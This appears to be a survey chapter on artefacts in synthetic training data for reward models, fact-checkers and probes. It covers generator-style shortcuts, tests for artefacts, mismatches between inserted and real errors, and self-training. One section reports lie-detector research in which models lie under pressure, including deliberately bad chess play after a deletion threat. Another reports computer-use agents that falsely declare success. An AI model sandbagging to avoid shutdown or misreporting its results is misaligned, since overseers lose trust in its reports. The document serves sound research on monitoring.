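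| Responses with the feature | Frequency | If p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | p(1 − q) | 63% | Always |
| Only the rejected one | (1 − p)q | 3% | Never |
| Both | pq | 27% | Half the time |
| Neither | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 7% | Half the time |

```
accuracy = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]
         = ½ + (p − q)/2
```

If q is larger than p, the classifier picks the response without the feature, so the general result is ½ + |p − q|/2. In the example, that is 63% plus half of 34%, or 80%. The proof assumes that the two models write independently, but the result holds without this assumption because p − q always equals the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected one has it.

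Under the pairwise loss, a reward model that could see only the bold type would do best by adding ln(0.63/0.03) = 3.04 points for it, which cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.36. In the 63% of pairs where only the chosen answer has bold type, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference then shrinks in magnitude from 0.5 to 0.045, so the model can learn little more about arithmetic from most of the dataset.

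More data doesn't remove the shortcut, because p and q are properties of the two generators and don't depend on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset only makes the shortcut more reliable. Chance moves the classifier's measured accuracy by about 4 points either way with 100 pairs, and by about 0.4 with 10,000.

An evaluator can also learn to use a feature whose gap is zero over the whole dataset. Suppose chosen responses have the feature 40 percentage points more often than rejected ones in mathematics and 40 points less often in casual chat, with equal numbers of each kind of prompt. The gaps cancel, so the feature is useless on average. But the evaluator can tell a mathematics prompt from a chat prompt, so it can learn opposite rules for the two and be right 70% of the time in each.

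Varying the generators helps because the gap in the formula becomes an average over all pairs of generators. If one pair has a gap of 0.6 and another a gap of −0.4, and each supplies half the data, the average is 0.1 and the feature predicts only 55% of the labels. This works only if the generators vary within each kind of prompt. Averaging also can't remove a habit that correlates with ability. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label no matter how many models the developer adds.

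### What fixed pairs of generators leave behind

In a preference dataset for OLMo 2, an open language model, a judge ranked responses from many models. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts, had a single pair of related models write new responses, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen.

They did not train standalone evaluators on this data. They trained language models directly with DPO, whose loss is the pairwise loss with an implicit reward in place of the score:

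```
implicit reward = (β / length) × ln(probability under the trained model
                                    / probability under the starting model)
```

Here β is a constant the developer sets. A shortcut lowers this loss just as it lowers a reward model's loss, but it affects what the trained model writes instead of how an evaluator ranks responses. The results are therefore indirect evidence about evaluators.

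The last column of the table averages the change over seven benchmarks and four trained models.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer | Median length difference, in characters | Benchmark change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 |
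| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 |

Choosing the longer answer would reproduce more than 80% of the labels for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. But length can't be the whole problem, because the best single pair had almost no length difference and still helped less than half as much as the judged data.

Curci and colleagues then looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from two pairs of models, one of them an OLMo 2 pair with little length difference. They recorded eleven features of each answer, such as bold text, bullet points, numbered lists and a row of hash marks before the result, but left out length. A simple classifier that saw only these features separated chosen from rejected answers with a ROC-AUC of 83% for the first pair and 100%, meaning perfect separation, for the second. The researchers picked the second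 pair to show how extreme the problem can get. Answers to one kind of question are also easier to tell apart by format than answers in a mixed dataset would be.

During training, the implicit reward ranked the chosen response first about 27% more often on single-pair data than on judged data, even though the models trained on single pairs did worse on the benchmarks. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the two datasets also differ in label accuracy, since a judge can choose the smaller model's answer when it is better, while a rule based on size always chooses the larger model's. Curci and colleagues did not retrain without the formatting cues because they could not list every cue in such a varied dataset.

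Some direct evidence indicates that reward models respond to which model wrote a text. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model scores outputs of the language model it was built from slightly higher than other reward models do. They also found that reward models trained on the preference data for Tülu, a family of open models, favoured Tülu's outputs more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

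### Testing for artefacts

A developer can check a dataset for artefacts before training an evaluator on it. The test hides the information that should decide the label and measures how well a classifier does without it:

1. Remove the prompts and keep only the responses, or reduce each response to style features such as length and formatting.
2. Train a classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.
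3. Test it on responses to prompts that were not in its training data, and compare the result with chance, which is 50% for pairs.

The test comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the main datasets, crowdworkers saw a first sentence and wrote a second one for each of the three labels, so the labels were set by construction, with people as the generators. The second sentence alone should reveal nothing about the label, so a classifier that sees only that sentence should be right about a third of the time. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that such a classifier was right on 67% of SNLI, the best-known dataset, and 53% of its successor MultiNLI. Crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction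 often used words like "nobody" and "no". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) reports the same test on ten datasets. Its classifier was right on 69% of SNLI, and on several of the other datasets it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label.

The result is harder to interpret for evaluators, because some of a response's quality is visible without the prompt. "You arrive at 16:05, because 95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes" contains a false statement whatever the question was, so a classifier that rejects it without seeing the prompt may have learned arithmetic. But "At 16:05" could be the right answer to another question, so a classifier that reliably rejects such answers without the prompt must be using an artefact. The test is therefore most informative for negatives that answer a changed instruction, like those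 of the Self-Taught Evaluator. Both responses in such a pair should be good answers to some instruction, so a score well above 50% would be a warning that the classifier is using artefacts.

Passing the test doesn't rule out every shortcut. A random reply from another conversation is still an ordinary reply, so a classifier that sees only the responses should do no better than chance. The well-known shortcut in that data is the word overlap between a reply and its conversation, which a classifier can't measure without seeing the conversation. A developer who suspects this shortcut can train a classifier on the number of shared words instead.

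In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the test on preference data for safety training. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier separated the two almost completely. When the model in training wrote both, the classifier's scores for the two overlapped. Across their datasets, the safest models came from data that was moderately easy to separate. Chance-level accuracy is not always ideal, because data that is very hard to separate may have nearly random labels.

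A related test feeds partial inputs to an already trained evaluator. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four problem sets, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reward model choosing among 16 solutions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model choosing among 8. Different language models wrote the solutions for the two columns.

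| What the reward model saw | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single solution, no choice) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Without the question, the Qwen model kept 1.7 of its 2.1 points of improvement, and the Llama model kept 7.4 of its 10.4. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself. That is reasonable, but a mathematical solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so checking it for consistency may be a legitimate way to find errors. With the wrong question, the Llama model's picks were worse than no selection at all, so it does use the question when it has one.

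These figures measure how much the reward models rely on the text of the solution, but not whether they rely on traces of who wrote it. Training a second reward model without questions and comparing the two would come closer to the original test, because it would show how much of the training signal can be learned without the question.

### Why such pairs can still be useful

Geng and colleagues, who developed the weaker-model method, respond to the leakage argument with experiments in which the difference in quality between two generators usually outweighed the irrelevant differences. Their model's score on MATH, where the answers are known, rose from 31.2 to 42.6 after it was trained on pairs from two small models. One of their eleven benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model as judge, so style could have raised that score. The average gain on the other ten was still more than four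 points.

GPT-4o relabelled these pairs and overruled about one size-based label in five, which should have weakened any artefact. If GPT-4o ignores the bold type in the earlier example, the share of labels that bold type predicts falls from 80% to 0.805 × 80% + 0.195 × 20% = 68%. Yet the model trained on the new labels scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the model trained on the old ones. Unless GPT-4o favoured the same irrelevant features, artefacts do not seem to have much hindered the model trained on the old labels.

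In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the useful signal in reasoning tasks by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of solutions. The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected solution, while the model that wrote the chosen ones varied. A judge rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step follows from the previous one. On that quality, chosen solutions outscored rejected ones by an average of 0.96 points when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them and 2.08 points when a 49-billion-parameter model did. As this gap widened, results on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, but results on science and programming improved steadily.

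The judge's ratings also helped select pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose ratings differed most on one of the qualities worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable quality to select on was how well the steps follow one another.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took both solutions from one 4-billion-parameter model, which removes any difference between generators, and varied which ones had the right final answer. The untrained model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics. Every combination scored higher, from 71.9% to 73.0%, even when the model was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. They infer that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. But if reversed labels also help, part of the gain may have nothing to do with the labels. Reversal lowered scores in an experiment by Geng and colleagues. Training an 8-billion-parameter model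 to prefer a smaller model's answers to its own reduced its average from 63.9 to 63.2, while training it to prefer its own raised the average to 64.3.

Neither paper compares its results with results from pairs matched for style. A stronger generator writes better solutions and also formats them differently, so widening the gap in ability can increase the difference in formatting as well as the difference in quality.

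Correctness can be a weak training signal. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels, which prefer the larger model's answer, with stored answers. Exactly one of the two answers was correct in only 18% to 24% of the pairs, and both were wrong in most of the rest. When only one was correct, it came from the larger model in 66% to 67% of pairs for reasoning tasks and 85% to 89% for tasks where the model acts as an agent. Suppose one pair in five has exactly one correct answer. An evaluator that recognises correct answers perfectly but guesses on the other pairs would match about 53% of the reasoning labels. A formatting habit that predicts 80% of those labels would lower the training loss far more.

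Geng et al. and Curci et al. got different results when they compared judged data with pairs that all came from the same two generators. Geng et al. used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which averaged 55.0 after training on the two-generator pairs and 54.8 after training on the judged dataset. Curci et al. used the 1-billion-parameter version, whose average rose by 4.8 points with judged data and fell by 0.1 with two-generator pairs. The generators, benchmarks and training settings all differed between the studies, so the cause is unclear.

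Artefacts are probably more dangerous in a reward model than in these experiments. A language model that learns to favour bold type along with better arithmetic may still score well in mathematics. But a reward model that adds three points for bold type reinforces it in every model it trains, and those models can raise their scores without improving their arithmetic.

### Making the two sources more alike

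Curci and colleagues tested whether using a wider range of generators reduces the damage. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results, then paired responses from different tiers and labeled the higher tier's response as chosen. They also tested a pool of only the models from their earlier experiments. The table shows average benchmark changes in points.

| Trained model | Single pairs | Earlier models, pooled | Nine models in tiers | Judged pool |
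|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5, 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral, 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators worked better than using single pairs for three of the four models, though much of the gain came from one instruction-following benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, two models did better with nine generators and two did worse.

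The remedy may have been only partial because models in the top tier always wrote the chosen response and models in the bottom tier always wrote the rejected one. Mixing models makes any single feature less predictive, but an evaluator that can identify which model wrote a response can still infer the label. When a judge ranks the responses instead, the same model's responses can be either chosen or rejected.

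A more direct solution is to take both responses from one model. Before selection, p equals q for every feature, and the formula gives 50%. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared this approach with several others on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested how often each trained model gave a harmful answer to prompts designed to elicit one. The average rate was 54% when GPT-4o had written the chosen responses and the model itself the rejected ones. It was 22% when a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of eleven models, and 14% when it picked them from the model's own responses. Comparing the last two figures is fairer because they came from the same selection procedure, while the first is not quite comparable because no reward model checked those labels. The choice of data made almost no difference on tests of general ability.

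Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, wanted to train a standalone reward model using only good example answers, which GPT-4 had written. Using those as chosen responses and a small model's answers as rejected ones risks teaching the reward model to recognise GPT-4's choice of verbs or its formatting. They therefore fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4's answers and took both responses from the small model, with the fine-tuned version's answer as chosen and the original version's as rejected.

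The reward model trained on these pairs selected better answers than the reward models trained directly on GPT-4's answers. Against a reward model trained on human preferences, it won 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with the rest ties. The models were small even for 2024, and GPT-4 judged the comparisons. Since fine-tuning also passes on some of GPT-4's style, GPT-4 may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

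When both responses come from one model, something else has to supply the label, and it can bring back the difference between p and q. For example, a judge that favours long answers will tend to choose the longer response. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a safeguard used in training LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model. The developers sample four responses from the model in training, have a judge score them, pair the best with the worst, and drop any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This limits how much the lengths differ, but not which response is longer. If the chosen response were 20% longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass the filter and length would still predict every label.

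Developers can also limit what the evaluator can learn. Ye and colleagues add a penalty to the pairwise loss, proportional to the squared correlation between the scores and features such as length or tone. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, go further and train a reward to separate expert answers from a model's own using only a small set of response features. This prevents traces outside that set from affecting the reward, but it also excludes any aspect of quality that the features don't capture.

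Removing known artefacts from the data may not be enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this on data that paired responses people had chosen with a model's own rejected responses. After training on the original pairs, the model gave harmful answers 51% of the time. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The chosen and rejected responses still came from different sources, and the researchers could not identify which of the remaining differences mattered.

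## How synthetic mistakes differ from real ones

Suppose a developer has removed every generation artefact from a dataset. Good and bad answers to questions like the train prompt match in length, formatting and vocabulary, and each bad answer contains one wrong digit. An evaluator can learn these labels only by checking the arithmetic. But the models it will later judge may add correctly but give the time in the wrong time zone, or state the departure time instead of the arrival time. If the training data contained no such mistakes, the evaluator has not been trained to catch them.

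An evaluator may be more accurate on held-out synthetic data than on real outputs either because the synthetic data contains artefacts or because it lacks some kinds of real mistake. The gap alone doesn't show which problem is the cause, but the two need different remedies, since matching the style of good and bad responses doesn't add a missing kind of mistake.

### Factual errors in summaries

Researchers ran into this problem early when checking whether summaries agree with their source articles. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced FactCC, the checker whose rule-based edits dialogue researchers later borrowed. They first studied real summaries and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. Their program then took sentences from news articles and swapped a name, number or pronoun,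 or negated a verb. They used unchanged sentences and paraphrases as correct examples, and trained BERT, an early language model, on the full set of about a million examples.

FactCC's accuracy was 74% on 503 sentences from real summarisation systems, which its developers had labelled themselves. This figure averages its accuracy on correct sentences and on incorrect ones, so guessing would score 50%. The same model reached only 52% when trained on existing datasets for two related tasks, textual inference and fact-checking. Synthetic errors of roughly the right kind were therefore much more useful for training than established data from related tasks. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce with an editing rule.

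Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured the gap between synthetic and real errors. They created synthetic errors by using FactCC's edits and by taking the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which they assumed would contain a factual error. They built separate training sets for two news collections and trained three types of checker on each. The table shows the range of accuracies across the checkers.

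| Training data | Held-out synthetic errors | Real errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | not applicable | 56% at best | 66–79% |

On XSum, checkers that caught nearly every synthetic error did little better than guessing on real ones. XSum pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary that often contains information missing from the article, so models trained on it learn to invent things. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors in one such model's summaries introduced new content. FactCC's name swaps can't produce this kind of error, because the replacement name always comes from the same article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition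 "at the U.S. Virgin Islands" when they were in hospital after a trip there.

Real errors with human labels also made poor training data when they came from the wrong collection (last row of the table), which suggests that the problem is not specific to synthetic data. Within XSum, however, labels carried over well between summarisation models. When Goyal and Durrett left out all examples from the model under test, accuracy changed by less than three points and rose for three of the four models.

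Held-out synthetic errors were also a poor guide to when to stop training. Accuracy on them rose steadily while accuracy on real errors fluctuated.

Later systems used errors that models had made themselves. In Gekhman and colleagues' TrueTeacher method, a large model labels model-written summaries. They compared it with older recipes by training an 11-billion-parameter checker on 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/Daily Mail articles. Falsesum, one of the older recipes, uses a trained model to fill gaps in human-written summaries with misplaced or invented details. The figures are ROC-AUC scores.

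| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail tests | XSum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written inference examples only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Training on Falsesum's more fluent errors gave the best result on the collection they came from, but on XSum the resulting checker was far worse than one trained without any synthetic summaries. TrueTeacher did well on both, but it had an advantage on XSum because the models that wrote its summaries had learned to summarise from XSum. The test articles were new, but the style of summary, and probably the typical errors, had already appeared in TrueTeacher's training data.

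Many newer fact-checkers still learn from synthetic data, now written by a language model. *FaithLens* (2025) lists several, including MiniCheck and FactCG. Their scores are hard to compare because the errors in their test sets have different origins. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish errors that arise naturally from those that researchers elicit under arranged conditions and those that researchers construct. They argue that a score describes a detector and a test set together, not the detector alone.

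Some detectors trained only on synthetic errors do transfer to real ones. *HalluGen* (2025) reports on one for image restoration, in which a network repairs a degraded image and may invent details. The detector's AUC was 0.91 on synthetic errors that contradicted the degraded image, 0.77 on synthetic errors compatible with it, and 0.73 on real errors. If real errors are mostly of the compatible kind, the drop from synthetic to real is small, from 0.77 to 0.73.

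In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into reviews of scientific papers and trained a detector only on these. It found all of the errors that experts had marked in authentic reviews. But catching every error is not enough in practice, because false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. For example, if 5% of sentences contain an error, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 20% of the sound sentences, about four out of five of its alarms will be false.

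### Inserted errors that match the model's own

If the problem is that synthetic errors differ from real ones, developers could make them more realistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They wanted models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, which are simple enough for a program to check every step.

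The researchers looked at the mistakes such models make and wrote a program to insert similar ones, such as a forgotten carry. One in five training solutions contained one to four inserted errors. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training loss included that sentence and the correction but not the error, so the models were not trained to make mistakes.

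Wu and colleagues checked whether the program's multiplication errors matched real ones, which came from copies of the models trained only on correct solutions. They collected 100 solutions with real errors from each model, then had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step as each real error. The program produced the exact real error at least once in 95% of cases for Qwen, 96% for Llama and 99% for Gemma. Yet the trained models noticed far fewer real errors than inserted ones.

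| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Real errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen did best at noticing real multiplication errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of inserted ones. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points for every model. Accuracy on Sudoku rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

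The Sudoku result is the most dramatic, but multiplication is the only task where Wu and colleagues checked whether the synthetic errors matched real ones. Gemma's drop from 83% to 20% on that task is therefore better evidence that matching the errors was not enough.

A likely reason is that the program inserted errors at random steps, while a model's own errors occur at steps that are hard for it. If a model gets nine out of ten additions right, about 90% of the inserted errors fall on additions it can do, and it can catch them by comparing the written result with its own answer. This comparison doesn't catch the model's own errors, because its answer at those steps is the wrong one. Wu and colleagues don't establish the mechanism, but they observed that when a model flagged a mistake and failed to correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again, which fits this explanation.

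This experiment trained models to check their own work rather than other models' work. Different steps may be hard for an evaluator built from a different model, so the result applies most directly to evaluators that share a base model with the system they judge.

Wu and colleagues also tried having language models insert the errors. In these early trials, the models often pointed out their own mistakes in the text or made mistakes that looked unnatural.

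### Detectors trained on models' own lies

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state, for example to detect deception while the model is in use. Natural examples of the behaviours that probes detect are rare, so developers usually train probes on text written for the purpose. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained on natural, prompted and off-policy data across eight behaviours. Off-policy data is text that did not come from the monitored model acting normally. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that Kirch, Dower and colleagues found the effect of the type of training data "varies greatly by behaviour". The effect was largest for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

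Lying is such a behaviour, and earlier lie detectors had failed on kinds of lies absent from their training data. One suspected cause was their training on off-policy lies. In the Anthropic-affiliated study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this by collecting lies that the models produced themselves.

The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one case, a model that had confirmed a celebrity's conviction denied it when playing the family's publicist. In another, a model chose a bad chess move after being warned that it would be deleted if it played too well. GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with access to the correct answers. This process produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

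Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. On the trained types, ROC-AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance). On the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the models achieved with prompting alone. Training on a wider variety of lies did not help.

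The detectors seem to have learned how lies look in a particular setting. Training on false denials of one ability carried over to deliberately bad chess, where the model also hides an ability, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. So off-policy data can't fully explain the earlier failures, although it may have contributed to them.

The labels may also be partly to blame. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the "lies" were not lies. A model that gives in to a user's opinion may be reacting to the wording of the question rather than trying to mislead, and a model playing a publicist may, in effect, hold different beliefs while in the role. They also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case it can't learn to report it. But a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored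 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, so at least some of the lies were detectable from the transcript.

### When one kind of mistake teaches another

Checkervarty's own experiments measure how far examples of one kind help with others. They trained probes to recognise three things: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. For each of 14 test sets, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the probe's ROC-AUC after training on n examples:

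```
score(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))
```

The curve rises from L towards U, and k sets its steepness. At n = m the probe has made half its total gain, so Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. The median m was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. If k is 1, a probe with 80 examples has made 78% of its gain when m is 22, but only 33% when m is 164.

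Instruction-following might be harder to recognise. To test this, Checkervarty sorted the training examples by the test set they resembled. The instruction data had six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, embellishing a text, or using an old document after the user supplied a new one. The other two concepts had four kinds of conversation each. Checkervarty then trained probes on one kind alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without the kind under test.

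| Median result | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size with only the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed examples needed to match one of the tested kind | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | two thirds |
| ROC-AUC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Each kind of mistake was about equally easy to learn from its own examples. The instruction probe needed more data mainly because an example of needless refusal taught it little about embellishment. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs to this lack of transfer.

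A developer can use such results to plan a dataset. With K kinds and a ROC-AUC of T when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, Checkervarty estimates how many mixed examples replace one of the right kind:

```
multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)
```

For instruction-following this gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 3, while the measured value is about 5. The estimate is rough, and it requires the developer to know which kinds exist. The probes averaged 0.71 after 590 examples when the generating models received only a definition of instruction-following and an example, and 0.84 when the prompt also listed the six kinds. Checkervarty wrote that list from knowledge of the test sets, and a developer facing unfamiliar failures would not have that knowledge.

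Adding more examples of the right kind did not fully solve the problem either. Probes trained on generated examples of a single kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, while those trained on examples from the same source as the test reached at least 0.99. But many of the test examples were also constructed, for instance using template refusals, so this gap does not measure how much synthetic mistakes differ from natural ones.

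### The coverage condition

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which a classifier trained on synthetic data also works on real data, under the assumption that the correct labelling rule is the same for both. The main condition is that anything that can occur in the real data can also occur in the synthetic data.

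How well it covers the real data matters too. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in real data, q(x) its probability in synthetic data, and e(x) the classifier's extra error on x compared with the best possible classifier. If p(x)/q(x) never exceeds C, then

```
real extra error = Σ p(x)·e(x) = Σ [p(x)/q(x)]·q(x)·e(x)
                 ≤ C × synthetic extra error
```

An input here is everything the classifier sees, including the context of a mistake. This helps explain how Wu and colleagues could reproduce nearly every real error and still fail. Suppose almost all real errors occur at hard steps, but only a tenth of the inserted ones do. The share of real errors at those steps is then about 10 times the share of inserted ones, so a model that misses 8% of the inserted errors could miss 80% of the real ones.

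Odunlami and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the ratio has no upper limit but large values are rare. This guarantee requires a lot of data. If the model can represent the correct rule exactly, halving their bound on the extra error takes 16 times as many examples when the ratio is bounded, and 256 times as many under one version of this looser condition.

The guarantee no longer holds if part of the real data has no synthetic counterpart. Suppose 30% of real cases involve a mistake that the generator never produces. Two evaluators could agree on every synthetic example, yet one could judge all of these real cases correctly while the other gets them all wrong. No amount of synthetic data would reveal the difference. This can happen even when the synthetic data looks very similar to the real data, because two sets of inputs can be extremely close together without sharing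 any points.

A classifier can exploit such a gap only if its output changes abruptly between similar inputs. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee when both the classifier and the true labelling rule change gradually across inputs. The guarantee depends on how many real examples lie too far from any synthetic one.

They also built a worst-case classifier, using 32,200 images that four generators had produced as counterparts to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on synthetic images but 99.25% on real ones, so it would pass any accuracy test that used only the synthetic images. However, they had to construct it deliberately. Among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those with fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to have fewer on real ones. Synthetic tests can therefore help rank evaluators, but they can't establish how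 well any of them will do on real data.

### Collecting real failures

Collecting real mistakes avoids guessing what they look like, but many developers still prefer to insert errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a test for hallucination detectors, gives the usual reasons. Natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, they differ between models, and people must be paid to find them. Developers also know exactly where an inserted error is.

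Agents that operate computers fail often, but labelling their failures is slow. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models do tasks on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu machines. Three annotators reviewed every run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Reviewing the 1,019 runs took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes each. The agents failed in 57% of the runs.

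These failures look different from the ones that rules produce. The rule-made negatives in OS-Oracle were single wrong actions, such as typing before clicking on the text field. In OSReward, annotators found errors of reasoning or planning in 86% of the failed runs. Many failed runs also ended with the agent declaring success. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges and found that they accepted such false successes much more often than they rejected real ones. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. Annotators had disagreed on most of these runs, so low scores are to be expected. The judges were also general-purpose models, so their leniency is not evidence about training on synthetic errors.

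Sun and colleagues then trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 judgements of agents' runs. The mistakes in this data were real, but the labels were pseudo-labels, with no new human labelling. A second stage of training concentrated on false successes. The models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, came closest to the accuracy of the most reliable commercial judges, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

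## What happens when an evaluator learns from its own labels

Developers can still use self-training when human labels cost too much and they have neither a stored answer nor a stronger judge. In self-training, the evaluator labels ordinary model outputs and then trains on those labels.

### The self-training loop

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. Its evaluator reads a prompt with two responses and predicts which one people would prefer.

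1. Train the evaluator on a small set of human-labelled pairs.
2. Have it predict the better response in each pair of a large unlabelled set.
3. Keep the predictions it makes with at least 80% confidence and treat them as labels.
4. Train it on the human-labelled pairs and the kept pairs together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new evaluator and label everything afresh.

The Self-Taught Evaluator does not follow this loop, despite its name, because its labels come from construction.

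It is not obvious that such a loop can teach an evaluator anything. Suppose it gives response A a 60% chance of being better than B. The pull of the pairwise loss on the score difference is the label minus the predicted probability:

```
label 0.6 (its own probability):   0.6 − 0.6 = 0
label 1   ("A is better"):         1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4
```

Training an evaluator on its own probability for a pair changes nothing. If the pipeline rounds that probability up to "A is better", training makes the evaluator more certain that A is better, whether or not it is. Any improvement has to come from the other pairs, because an evaluator that learns a rule fitting most of the labels can get the few mislabeled pairs right.

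### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator that tends to favour longer answers labels 1,000 unlabelled pairs of answers. In 800 ordinary pairs, it picks the better answer 90% of the time. In the other 200, the longer answer is the worse one, so the evaluator is right only 30% of the time. A student then trains on all 1,000 labels and learns whichever rule fits most of the labels in each group.

| Pairs | Evaluator right | Student right |
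|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (800) | 720 (90%) | 800 (100%) |
| Longer answer is worse (200) | 60 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| All (1,000) | 780 (78%) | 800 (80%) |

Among the ordinary pairs, 720 labels are correct and 80 are wrong, so the student learns to judge these pairs correctly. Among the pairs with a worse long answer, 140 labels favour the long answer and 60 the short one, so the student learns to pick the long answer every time. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy sees a gain of two points and runs another round. That round changes nothing, because the student already labels every pair by the rule it learned.

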